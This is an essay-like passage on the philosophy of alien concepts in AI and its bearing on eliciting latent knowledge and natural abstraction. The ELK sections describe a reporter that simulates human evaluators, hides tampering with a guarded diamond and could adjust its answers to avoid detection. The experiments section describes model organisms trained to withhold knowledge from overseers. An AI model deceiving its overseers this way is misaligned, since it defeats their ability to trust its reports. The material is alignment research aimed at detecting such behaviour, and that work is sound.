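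The stronger reading is hard to make precise. One proposal is that each part of the sentence must correspond to a part of the fact. But Eklund points out that "this emerald is grue" seems to match the fact that the emerald is grue just as well as "this emerald is green" matches the fact that it is green. To rank one above the other, we would need to say that greenness exists in some fuller sense than grueness does, and the ranking would then depend mostly on that claim rather than on the form of the sentence.

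Richardson argues in *How to Speak an Alien Language* (2026) that human languages can present whatever an alien language can. If angels use the word "flurg", we can introduce a word F that refers to whatever "flurg" refers to, if anything. We borrow references like this all the time. A police officer can call whoever robbed a shop "Pete the Robber" and then talk about him without knowing who he is.

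Eklund had anticipated this move. He replied that F might refer to the same thing as "flurg" but wouldn't represent it the same way.

Richardson answers that we can borrow the way of representing as well. The crossbar of the letter "A" could stand for Socrates, the upside-down V for wisdom, and the join between them for his being wise. The letter would then display an object with a property after all. What a sign displays depends on how its users read it. More generally, two systems share a structure if some mapping h preserves how their parts combine:

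h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∘ h(b),

where ∗ combines parts in one system and ∘ combines them in the other. Richardson concludes that nothing prevents a human word from having the same relevant structure as an alien one.

His case is strong for reference and weaker for structure. In the Socrates example, we know both structures, so we can check that the mapping works. Richardson concedes that he can't construct the mapping for an unknown language, because that would mean stating the alien structure in his own terms. He just stipulates that F has whatever form matters. He allows that this stipulation may be impossible to carry out in practice, and claims only that nobody has shown why it couldn't succeed in principle.

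### Knowing what a word means and thinking with it

Even if the borrowing works, a human who says F seems to be missing something. Richardson attributes this to a lack of understanding, of which he distinguishes two kinds. A person *indirectly* understands an utterance if they know, believe or perceive that it means X, and *directly* understands it if hearing it leads them to believe or entertain X itself. We can indirectly understand the angels' word by knowing that it refers to whatever they refer to. To understand it directly, we would have to think what they think, which may take mental abilities we lack.

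Richardson therefore calls a language alien if directly understanding all of it takes cognitive resources (mental states, attitudes and processes) that human languages don't use, or takes using familiar resources in fundamentally different ways. One new connective could be enough to make a language alien. Someone might understand the sentences A and B but have no idea what to think on hearing "A ⊓ B".

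An alien language can still be accessible to people under this definition. Richardson imagines a language that people can directly understand only by forming mental images. If understanding English doesn't require images, the new language counts as alien, although people who can form images might learn it. Only concepts that need resources no human has or could acquire would be inaccessible.

### Giving a feature a name

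Researchers might name a feature they can't explain, such as one that improves a weather network's forecasts, and call a storm "gloobish" when the feature responds to it. Cappelen and Dever, who coined the word, distinguish two ways to give it a meaning. With *semantic deference*, the machine is part of the meaning, so "gloobish" means "has the property that this feature picks out". With *metasemantic deference*, the machine only fixes which property the word stands for, and the word means that property, just as "red" means red.

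Semantic deference is easy but gives people little understanding. Cappelen and Dever note that we could define an English word as meaning whatever a line of Greek means without understanding the line any better. A deeper kind of deference would make the concept part of our language, but they aren't sure it is possible with a machine. Deferring to someone may require respecting their knowledge, and AI systems may not have knowledge in the relevant sense.

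People can do a good deal even with the easy kind. If every gloobish storm weakens by morning and tonight's storm is gloobish, forecasters can conclude that tonight's storm will weaken by morning without knowing what the word stands for. They can also say that one storm is more gloobish than another if the feature's activity comes in degrees. But they couldn't recognize a gloobish storm without the network, and the word wouldn't help them guess why it weakens. People who have only the definition of a "likely" answer are in the same position. Gemma learned to use a new word for that concept, but it doesn't follow that Gemma understood the word directly in Richardson's sense, which concerns beliefs and thoughts.

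On Eklund's account, the name "gloobish" can mislead because it is an adjective, so anyone who uses it assumes that the feature attributes a property to a storm. Some features don't attribute properties at all. The paired features in Gemma that marked casinos in one text and healthcare in another would be bizarre as adjectives. If they track which current topic is active, they are more like "the former" and "the latter", which also refer to different things in different passages. Researchers who can't describe a feature with an adjective should try other parts of speech before concluding that it is a very strange predicate.

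On Richardson's account, we need to know whether people could come to think with the new word. Failing to do so on the first day is only weak evidence that they never could. An English speaker who has just learned *übermorgen* may have to translate it into "the day after tomorrow" each time, but probably doesn't after a year in Germany. In a teaching test, researchers could look for the same change by asking people to draw quick conclusions from sentences containing the new word, without the network or a written definition. If people could work out the answers on paper but never learned to do so quickly and unaided, they might lack a mental resource, or they might have run out of working memory. Repeating the test with a familiar concept of equal complexity would help to distinguish these explanations.

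### How far Eklund goes on AI

Eklund sets aside doubts about whether AI systems really use language and starts from an argument by the philosopher Gabe Dupre. Dupre, following Chomsky, holds that people learn languages partly through innate structures specific to language. Deep learning instead uses general methods to reproduce its training data. If he is right, a language model might use quite different means to produce sentences that look the same as a person's, and those sentences might have a different structure. This would be the reverse of "Socrates Plato", which looks alien but has a familiar meaning.

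Eklund says it is "very unclear" how plausible this is. The idea fits the cognition-first view, which he regards as shaky, and he sees no reason why a system with only general learning methods couldn't learn English with its actual structure. He allows that it may be most reasonable to treat the model's sentences as meaning what ours do. Linguists have also had some success studying language models with ideas from human grammar, which is mild evidence against a deep difference. It seems safer to accept Eklund's more modest suggestion that if AI systems that process language differently from people developed their own language, we would have no reason to assume it was built like ours. He labels the paper work in progress.

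### What to look for in a network

In a review of Eklund's *Alien Structure*, Mahant (2025) observes that we can examine only the vehicle of a representation, such as a sentence or a map. To detect a difference in content, we need assumptions about how content depends on the vehicle. Looking inside a network doesn't remove this difficulty, because activations are vehicles too.

It does rule out some tempting evidence. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund calls it "relatively trivial" that other beings might communicate by electric impulses or odors instead of sounds. Spreading a concept over many neurons is a difference of this kind. Imagine two neurons in which wetness has the direction (1, 1) and coldness the direction (1, −1). The activity

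(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

represents something quite wet and slightly cold, although neither neuron stands for wetness or coldness. The representation is distributed, but its content is two familiar properties in different degrees.

Continuous representations don't automatically differ in structure either. English speakers can say that 37.2 millimeters of rain fell, and a network that represents rainfall by a smoothly varying number may represent the same thing. Maps are a harder case. The philosopher Michael Rescorla has argued that maps don't use predicates, partly because an area without blue represents land without water, whereas a text that doesn't mention water leaves open whether there is any. An inactive feature in a network might similarly represent that something is absent. But English can also state that there is no water somewhere, and according to Mahant, Eklund argues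 in his book that maps may differ from sentences only in their vehicles.

Better evidence would come from how a network combines its representations. Eklund, drawing on the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, gives three marks of predication and similar operations: they combine a fixed number of separate parts, work for nearly any parts of the right kind, and give the parts unequal roles. To look for these marks, researchers could have a network read "The cup is red and the plate is blue," swap the parts of its activity that seem to represent the two colors, and ask what color the cup is. If the network answers "blue", and the same kind of edit works for other objects and properties, it represents objects as having properties in a fairly familiar way.

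Suppose instead that no such edit works, although the network answers correctly about combinations it has never seen. This failure wouldn't be enough to show that the network's concepts differ in structure, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong kind of edit. They would also need an account of how the network combines its representations that predicts the effects of new edits better than any equally simple account in terms of objects, properties and relations. They would probably write this account in mathematics, so a skeptic could again say that the structure was familiar all along. Eklund could reply that the mathematics describes the structure without presenting it. Either way, the researchers could teach the account to people and test whether they learn to reason with it.

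## What each verdict means for eliciting latent knowledge

If people could ask a network about the things they care about and trust its answers, they could leave many of its concepts unexplained. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a network to report what it knows, even when nobody can check the report. A network "knows" a fact, in the loose sense used here, if it represents the fact internally and uses it to make predictions.

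### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety group, sets out the problem with a story. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system is built around a *predictor*, a network that takes the first part of a video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The system then looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep the diamond safe and another might let a thief swap it for a fake, and the two videos could look the same.

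To predict the video of the fake correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap somehow. The owners want to ask whether the diamond is still there, so they train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer, and they have to hope it answers correctly in other cases.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* works out where the diamond is from the predictor's activity. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people. If the training labels contain predictable mistakes,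 the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this worry into a theorem. If o is what a model observes and P stands for its own probabilities, they call the answer y to a question about Y honest when

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other answer y′.

The theorem covers training that rewards answers according to an evaluator's best judgment and doesn't favor some equally capable models over others. Such training may produce a model that simulates the evaluator, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training, provided the evaluator would make one in some other situation. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't rule out methods that also examine the model's internal activity.

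The proof assumes that the model and the people divide the world into the same variables. Eliciting latent knowledge can therefore fail even if every concept in the network has an ordinary English name.

### How the concepts come apart

Christiano and colleagues arrived at the problem of ontology mismatch by trying to improve the training data. They treated the work as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another describes a case where it would fail.

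First, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90. The operator's label then exposes a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter that imitates someone who checks all hundred flaws would pass. Next, AI assistants could teach people new science to help them label harder cases. A reporter could imitate these better-informed people too, and would fail only where the predictor had learned something they hadn't.

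The last proposal would close the gap in knowledge by having people adopt the best model of the world that training can find and use it to label the cases. But that model might have no variable that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so its users could predict the video perfectly but still be unable to say where the diamond was. Mismatch is the hard case because people would need a translation before they could produce the better labels that help against the earlier failures. Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether finding the translation made up 50 percent of the remaining difficulty or 5 percent.

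*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes several kinds of mismatch between a predictor's concepts and ours. A predictor might represent the world as atoms where people think in solid objects. This case is easy to picture, but the paper describes it as unlikely to be the main problem. A predictor might also forecast politics from principles of sociology that never mention any individual's beliefs. The paper's greatest concern is messy mismatches, where people wouldn't even recognize the predictor's categories as abstractions. Its evidence was that nobody could interpret much of what happens inside language models. That is weak evidence, since many features that look strange turn out to be noise or to have a plain function.

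### Two directions of mismatch

A machine may have a concept that people lack, or it may lack a concept that people have. These two mismatches are easy to confuse. The tests for alien concepts address the first. The question about the diamond raises the second, because the reporter has to find diamonds in a network that may not represent them as such.

Conway's Game of Life provides simple examples of both. It takes place on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal after four steps. Giving each cell's row and column, one glider goes from

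(1,2), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2), (3,3)

to

(2,3), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3), (4,4).

Only one cell is live both times, so the glider isn't a fixed set of cells. Steinhart's *Ontology in the Game of Life* uses set theory to construct the glider from cells as a higher-level object.

In one version of the example by Christiano and colleagues, the predictor simulates every cell, while a person sees only the number of live cells in each large square of the grid. The person explains the counts by objects that move or stay put. "Glider" is then a concept that the person has and the predictor lacks, but the translation is easy to define. A glider passes through four shapes and can travel in four directions, so there are sixteen patterns to look for. The direct translator computes

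P(glider) = the sum of P(board) over all boards that contain one of the sixteen patterns,

where a board is a complete arrangement of live and dead cells.

The human simulator can go wrong even in a very small case. A pattern called a boat also has five live cells, but it never changes. If the count in a square stays at 5, the square may contain a boat, or a glider that hasn't yet reached the edge. Suppose the predictor uses earlier counts and the exact rules to give boards with a glider a probability of 80 percent. A person who knows only that the count is steady might think a boat is 90 percent likely. The direct translator then answers "glider", while the human simulator answers "boat". If people had labeled only cases where they saw the count of 5 move from one square to the next, both reporters would have scored perfectly in training.

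*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier treatment of the example, describes a person who thinks in terms of gliders, still patterns and "soup" (areas that change in a seemingly random way). This person has never heard of a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, and mistakes one for soup. If the predictor has a concept of guns, an honest reporter would announce that a billion gliders are about to come out of some soup. The answer is true and uses only the person's own concepts, but the person would consider it almost impossible and might well mark it wrong. People who lack a concept can therefore give wrong training labels even for questions that never mention it.

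It can also make the evidence misleading. In the same post, people protect a glider with thick walls of still patterns. An attacker turns part of a wall into soup that regulates itself to keep the live cell counts unchanged. The human simulator keeps reporting a solid wall while the attacker gets through.

Even when a translation exists, it may not be simple. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that each human feature is exactly a weighted sum of a very capable model's features. This assumption fails for gliders if the predictor represents only cells. Neither an empty board nor a board with one live cell contains a glider, so every cell's weight would have to be zero. The sum would then also be zero for the five live cells that make up a glider. Researchers have found many human concepts represented this simply in large models, which supports the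 assumption for those concepts but doesn't guarantee it for the rest.

### What people call a tree

A network may also have a concept that is close to a human one but not quite the same. Leo Gao's example, in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, is the concept of a tree. People have a procedure for deciding whether an object is a tree, and a network that predicts what people do will benefit from learning it. But a good enough fake would fool the procedure, and people don't mean to count fakes as trees. They mean something closer to whatever they would call a tree after studying as much biology as they liked. Gao doubts that this ideal is always well defined, since the studying might never settle the matter. Either way, the fallible procedure is more useful than the ideal for predicting what people will say today.

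Gao argues that asking a language model about *actual* trees leaves the language model with the same problem, even though it understands English. He imagines a person sitting beside a computer that simulates a room molecule by molecule. The person understands what "the actual thing" means but still has to work out which molecules make it up. A commenter suggested training the model on live feedback from someone who wants a tree cut down. Gao answered that this person would be fooled if the model replaced the tree with a papier-mâché one.

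Gao's argument is convincing about the word "tree", but the network may still represent the difference between a tree and a fake. Papier-mâché falls apart in the rain, so a predictor that has to forecast next week's video will do better if it represents what the object is made of, even if everyone in the video is fooled. However, training it to predict people's words gives it no reason to connect this difference with the word "tree". Gao's main hope is that some abstractions are universal enough to make the connection easy, though he expects more capable models to move further from human concepts.

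### If the concept is only unnamed

The verdict on a machine's concept determines mainly what people can check. Suppose the predictor predicts a theft using the concept of a camera that replays the quietest minute of the previous night. English has no word for such a camera, but it can be described in a phrase. The question "Is the diamond still there?" has an honest answer, which people can check by comparing the recordings from the two nights. They can also stage such thefts and use them as training cases.

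Training can still produce a human simulator, because a reporter may learn to imitate people who know about the replay trick. It would then answer correctly about replays but incorrectly about the next trick nobody had thought of. A good description of an unnamed concept therefore lets people label more cases, but does not ensure that training finds the direct translator.

### If people could learn it

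Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that people don't know. Whether the diamond is still there has as clear an answer as before, and people could check it once they had learned the physics, but they might not learn it in time. The researchers want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor, because developers would be tempted to skip one that needed much more. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one to explain why they fold that way. Similarly, the vault's AI could use a concept years before anyone had taught it to people.

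A verdict of "learnable" is too vague for eliciting latent knowledge. Go players have had years to study AlphaGo's moves, but a concept that takes years to learn would not help someone who has to approve a plan tonight. A useful verdict would include how long the learning takes, what resources it requires, and whether it can happen before the network acts on the concept.

Understanding an existing model may be much quicker than discovering what it contains from scratch. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to being given the code of a simulation we live in. Civilization might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules, but only a few years to match the code to familiar objects. The quasi-Riemann proof is somewhat encouraging because experts unpacked it in less than two weeks. But they had a complete written argument to work from, and anyone studying a network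 has only its numbers.

Until people learn the model's concepts, a reporter can imitate the best-informed people available. It will pass every test they know how to set, and its first failure may involve a concept they haven't learned.

### If no human could learn it

The question about the diamond may still be answerable even if a concept is inaccessible, because the question is about the stone, not how a thief removed it. Similarly, we can define whether a Game of Life board contains a glider without understanding what produced the glider. Christiano and colleagues limit their aim to such questions and call this *narrow* elicitation. They accept that important events may happen that people have no way to ask about.

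People could look for suspicious patterns across many answers, even though they couldn't check the answer by following the predictor's reasoning. Suppose some harmless-looking action often leads to tampering, for reasons nobody can understand. Given that action, the predictor estimates a 49 percent chance of tampering and, independently, a 1 percent chance that the vault stops the thief. People would estimate 1 percent for both. The diamond looks safe on camera if either happens, so the predictor expects it to look safe about half the time.

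| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | about 25% | about 25% | almost never |

When the diamond looks safe, people would consider the two explanations equally likely, so the human simulator reports each one in half of those cases. It almost never reports both events together, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 percent of the time. People could notice this pattern without understanding the action. But a dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to remove the correlation, and Christiano and colleagues think it might do so with little extra computation.

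Other remedies become less reliable as the two sets of concepts grow further apart. One could penalize complicated reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. But the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts become more remote, while the simulation does not. One could also reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator largely ignores that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a bad reporter could get around this by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

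A different approach tries to avoid translation. In the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), Christiano imagines scientists who don't know the rules of the game and have only two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. But on 0.01 percent of steps, the second fires exactly 100 steps after the first, which is a hundred times as often as chance alone would produce. The scientists suspect that something travels between the sensors and call it a glider. They train a model that reproduces the pattern and search inside it for an explanation. One possible explanation is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear in the starting grid and nothing gets in their way.

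To judge a new case, the scientists check whether every explanation of nearly all of the pattern in the training data also covers the new case. If any of them doesn't, they flag the case as possibly not a glider. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the same method to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. If a computer could do all of this, it wouldn't matter whether people could understand the explanation.

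However, the method may reject real gliders. The usual explanation includes how gliders form, so the method would count a glider from a glider gun as an anomaly, even though it is a real glider. Christiano suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two sensors' firing, which would be the moving glider rather than whatever produced it. He isn't sure that this works, and researchers would first need a way to find such explanations in large networks.

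*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) acknowledges a related gap in its proposal for an honest system. The system can answer questions about whatever it can put into words, but its internal representations might also contain beliefs it can't express as statements.

### Are inaccessible concepts harmless?

If the questions people care about use human concepts, it may not matter which concepts the machine uses to answer them. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that alien concepts may matter little for automated methods such as eliciting latent knowledge, although they would make the work harder, and that they would probably defeat direct attempts to read a network's reasoning. Narrow elicitation gives this some support, but the suggestion is harder to defend when the human concept itself stops giving a clear answer.

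If someone replaced the atoms of the diamond one by one over many years, people might disagree about whether the original diamond was still in the vault. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask why the diamond looks the same. The answer "because nobody has touched it" is clearly false, whatever one thinks about the identity of diamonds. They say the same about a chair that someone replaces piece by piece within a minute. The reporter doesn't have to settle the question of identity if it can distinguish the ordinary explanation from the unusual ones.

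This also works, up to a point, for concepts that rest on a false theory. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, Christiano and colleagues would like the answer to be that miasma was present, because the word refers to whatever usually makes people fall ill together. If someone had poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. The less the false theory has to do with the real cause, the harder it is to say what an honest answer would be.

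Asking about causes can also change the question. The rule in Christiano's post on gliders counts a strawberry that a robot picks in a field as a strawberry, but not an atom-for-atom copy or one grown from a copied genome. Many people would call the last one a strawberry. The rule seems about right for the owner of a diamond, who wants that particular stone back. But if someone asks whether a cake contains strawberries, the rule could give an answer they would reject.

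Christiano and colleagues argue that unclear cases shouldn't arise if things are going well, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. That is a sensible reason to treat an unclear case as a warning, but the reporter has to be able to give it. A comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* points out that the same easy cases can fit two situations in which a new question has different right answers. A safe method must therefore sometimes decline to answer, and a reporter that can only say yes or no would hide the fact that a case is unclear.

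The suggestion fails for harms that people don't know how to ask about. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer, and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The person has eaten well and nobody has threatened them, so honest answers to the obvious questions would be reassuring. If the advertisement worked through a regularity that no human could understand, even a careful investigator might find nothing. Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation wouldn't catch this. They propose comparing many futures that look equally good beforehand and distrusting a conclusion that people reach in only a few of them, but they haven't worked out the details. So an inaccessible concept may be harmless when the question is about a diamond, provided that training finds the right reporter,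 but it can still be dangerous in cases like the advertisement.

### What the experiments test

Most experiments on eliciting latent knowledge study models that represent an answer in ordinary human terms but don't give it. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models in 2023 to make systematic errors in response to cues such as the name Bob in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could often still recover the correct answers. In 2025 other researchers trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word, and compared ways of extracting it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored Chinese models instead of models built for the purpose. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues trained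 a model that more robustly withholds what its overseer would miss, but the withheld answers also use familiar concepts.

Some methods try to do without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of claims as true or false and searched for the labels with the highest score

αP − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, I counts the contradictions, and α sets their relative weight. On tests of school mathematics and common misconceptions, models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on the correct answers.

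One of their tests is fairly close to the diamond case. The model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. People got 60 percent right, and the model got 80 percent with labels it had produced itself. It evidently used cues that people missed. But the category was an ordinary human one, and nobody tested whether people could learn the cues.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method couldn't solve. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The model was told only to choose the better poem, and it did no better than chance. This is the closest these experiments come to a human concept that the machine lacks, but it isn't very close, because a language model can easily recognize the word "sun". The model failed because it was given no indication that mentioning the sun made a poem better.

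In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested a range of such methods, which used either no labels or labels from an easier task. When asked about the accuracy of politicians' statements, most methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead. A second test mixed solutions to math problems with political opinions, and a good method should have been confident about the math and given the opinions scores in the middle. No method handled these difficulties reliably. The second test is relevant to border cases because it measures whether a method shows that a question has no definite answer.

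Two new training methods might also help with a model that withholds answers, but neither provides the translation that a model with very different concepts would need. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model what that quality is, in the hope that the model will later answer as if to an ideal evaluator. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the first persona knows.

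In none of these experiments did researchers deliberately give a model a concept that people lack and then ask a question whose answer depends on it. They could do this with AlphaZero. They could train a reporter to answer "Will White win back the pawn?" using only positions that strong players judge correctly, then test it on positions where the players are usually wrong and AlphaZero, using one of its unfamiliar concepts, is right. Playing out the positions would supply reliable answers, so researchers could detect a reporter that had learned to imitate the players. They could then teach the same players the concept and see whether their labels produce a more honest reporter.

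## What natural abstraction predicts about alien concepts

A reporter for the diamond vault would be much easier to train if the predictor already had a concept of diamonds close to the human one. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, thinks capable networks will usually have such concepts. His *natural abstraction hypothesis*, from 2021, is that many different minds will converge on the same high-level summaries of the world, including ordinary human concepts. If he is right, networks may have many concepts that nobody has named, but people should be able to learn nearly all of them.

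### Three claims in one hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims. One of them, *abstractability*, is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that is relevant far away. For example, when balls bounce in a sealed box, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow with each collision until the positions are unpredictable. The energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so someone predicting the box's state an hour from now can ignore everything else. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox we need only its angle.

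*Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.

Abstractability and convergence could be true while human-compatibility is false. This would happen if the world had good summaries that people have missed and networks all found them. Networks would then share concepts that people lack. Similarity between two networks is therefore weak evidence that either of them resembles us.

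### What makes a latent natural

Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to define these summaries mathematically. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes without observing it directly, as a physicist might use temperature to explain the motion of molecules. Suppose a system has parts X₁, …, Xₙ. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

independence: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ);
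redundancy: Λ can be recovered from the remaining parts when any one part is dropped.

Independence means that Λ accounts for everything the parts have in common. Redundancy means that Λ contains nothing peculiar to one part.

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it in two batches. One coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. Let Λ be the chosen coin. Once we know the coin, seeing the first batch doesn't help us predict the second, so independence holds exactly. Redundancy requires that we can still identify the coin after dropping either batch, so each batch must be enough on its own. The table gives the average uncertainty about the coin after one batch, where 1 bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options.

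| Flips in the batch | Remaining uncertainty about the coin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.88 bits |
| 10 | 0.32 bits |
| 100 | less than 0.0001 bits |

The choice of coin is very nearly a natural latent when the flips come in batches of 100, but not when they come singly, because one flip gives too little information about which coin was chosen.

The total number of heads is not a natural latent, because the two batches are not independent once the total is known. If the total is 137 and the first batch contains 70 heads, the second must contain 67.

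Most everyday concepts fit the definition less neatly than coins or temperature do. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't recoverable from each part of the animal. One way around this is to treat large groups of dogs as the parts, because you can learn fairly well what dogs are like from any thousand of them. But Wentworth has acknowledged that requiring a latent to be recoverable from every single part is too strict for most everyday concepts, and that requiring it to be recoverable after dropping just one part is too weak.

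### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about translating between two minds, Alice and Bob. They use the strict form of redundancy, in which each part alone determines the latent. They also assume that

1. Alice and Bob divide some part of the world into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂;
2. they assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in those parts;
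3. each of them has a latent that makes the two parts independent.

Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. By the theorem, she can be sure of this if and only if her latent is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, each part contains the information in it. Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts have in common, so it must contain that information too. This conclusion needs nothing weaker than the strict redundancy condition, under which Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂. Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent, because the two parts are trivially independent given X₁, so Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁. He could equally well use X₂, so it has to be a function of X₂ as well.

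The result also holds approximately. Write H(Λ_A | Λ_B) for Alice's uncertainty about her own latent once she knows Bob's. If independence fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

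This result guarantees only that a translation function exists. The function might be too long for anyone to find or use, so the result doesn't show that people can understand a machine's concepts. It also doesn't guarantee that a given system has a natural latent.

The assumption of equal predictions is a bigger obstacle. To show that people could express a machine's natural concept, we must put the machine in Alice's place and people in Bob's. People must then predict the two parts as well as the machine does and have some explanation of how the parts are connected. Before their training, the ophthalmologists could not tell men's retinas from women's, so they didn't share the network's predictions and the theorem didn't apply to them. The guarantee is strongest where people already predict well, which is where alien concepts are least likely.

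A small difference in predictions can lead to very different concepts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a communication channel that carries a million bits. One person is almost certain that the output copies the input, and another is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The natural latent is the whole message for the first person and nothing for the second, although about 50 bits of evidence would move either to the other's view. A network and a person could similarly form very different concepts after seeing slightly different evidence. But a little more evidence might also bring their concepts back into agreement, so the difference would be a poor reason to call the network's concept inaccessible.

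The theory is unfinished. There was an invalid step in an early proof that any approximate natural latent implies one that can be computed exactly from the data, and a new proof appeared in August 2026. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests that researchers could use such a result by searching a dataset for three variables, any two of which are independent given the third, and then computing what the three have in common. They could then test human-compatibility fairly directly by asking whether people recognize what the search found.

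### What it predicts for each verdict

Wentworth expects AI systems to have unfamiliar concepts, which he compares to snow in a discussion of the hypothesis. People who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but if they moved somewhere snowy they would immediately recognize it as a distinct kind of thing. Similarly, an AI that has seen different data may have concepts that people lack, but Wentworth thinks people could use most of them.

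He makes an exception for AI systems with far more computing hardware than a brain, which might use abstractions too big to fit in one. On this view, if people can't access a concept, the reason should be its size. But size doesn't always prevent people from having a usable concept. The properties that dogs have in common include a genome more than two billion letters long, which nobody could memorize, yet small children learn what a dog is.

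| Verdict on a machine's concept | If natural abstraction holds | If it mostly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Common | Less common |
| Learnable | Common where the network has seen things people haven't | Possible, but often only as a rough approximation |
| Inaccessible because of its size | Possible in systems much larger than a brain | Common |
| Inaccessible although compact | Very rare | Common |

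The last row would provide the clearest test. If independently trained networks all developed the same compact concept, and people still couldn't learn it with good teaching, plenty of time and suitable aids, that would be strong evidence against human-compatibility. Failure to learn a concept found in only one network would be much weaker evidence, because the hypothesis allows individual networks to have quirks.

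A successful teaching test is only modest evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis if researchers had already selected the concepts for being easy to teach, as in the AlphaZero study.

### Yudkowsky's doubts and a mind made of quantum fields

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looks for the one assumption that best explains why he is so much less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. His best guess is that Yudkowsky, who in 2022 described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", rejects natural abstraction, at least where it matters most. Wentworth gives this view a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 percent. If it is right, he says, people can't rely on giving an AI instructions, because the instructions may have no faithful translation into its concepts.

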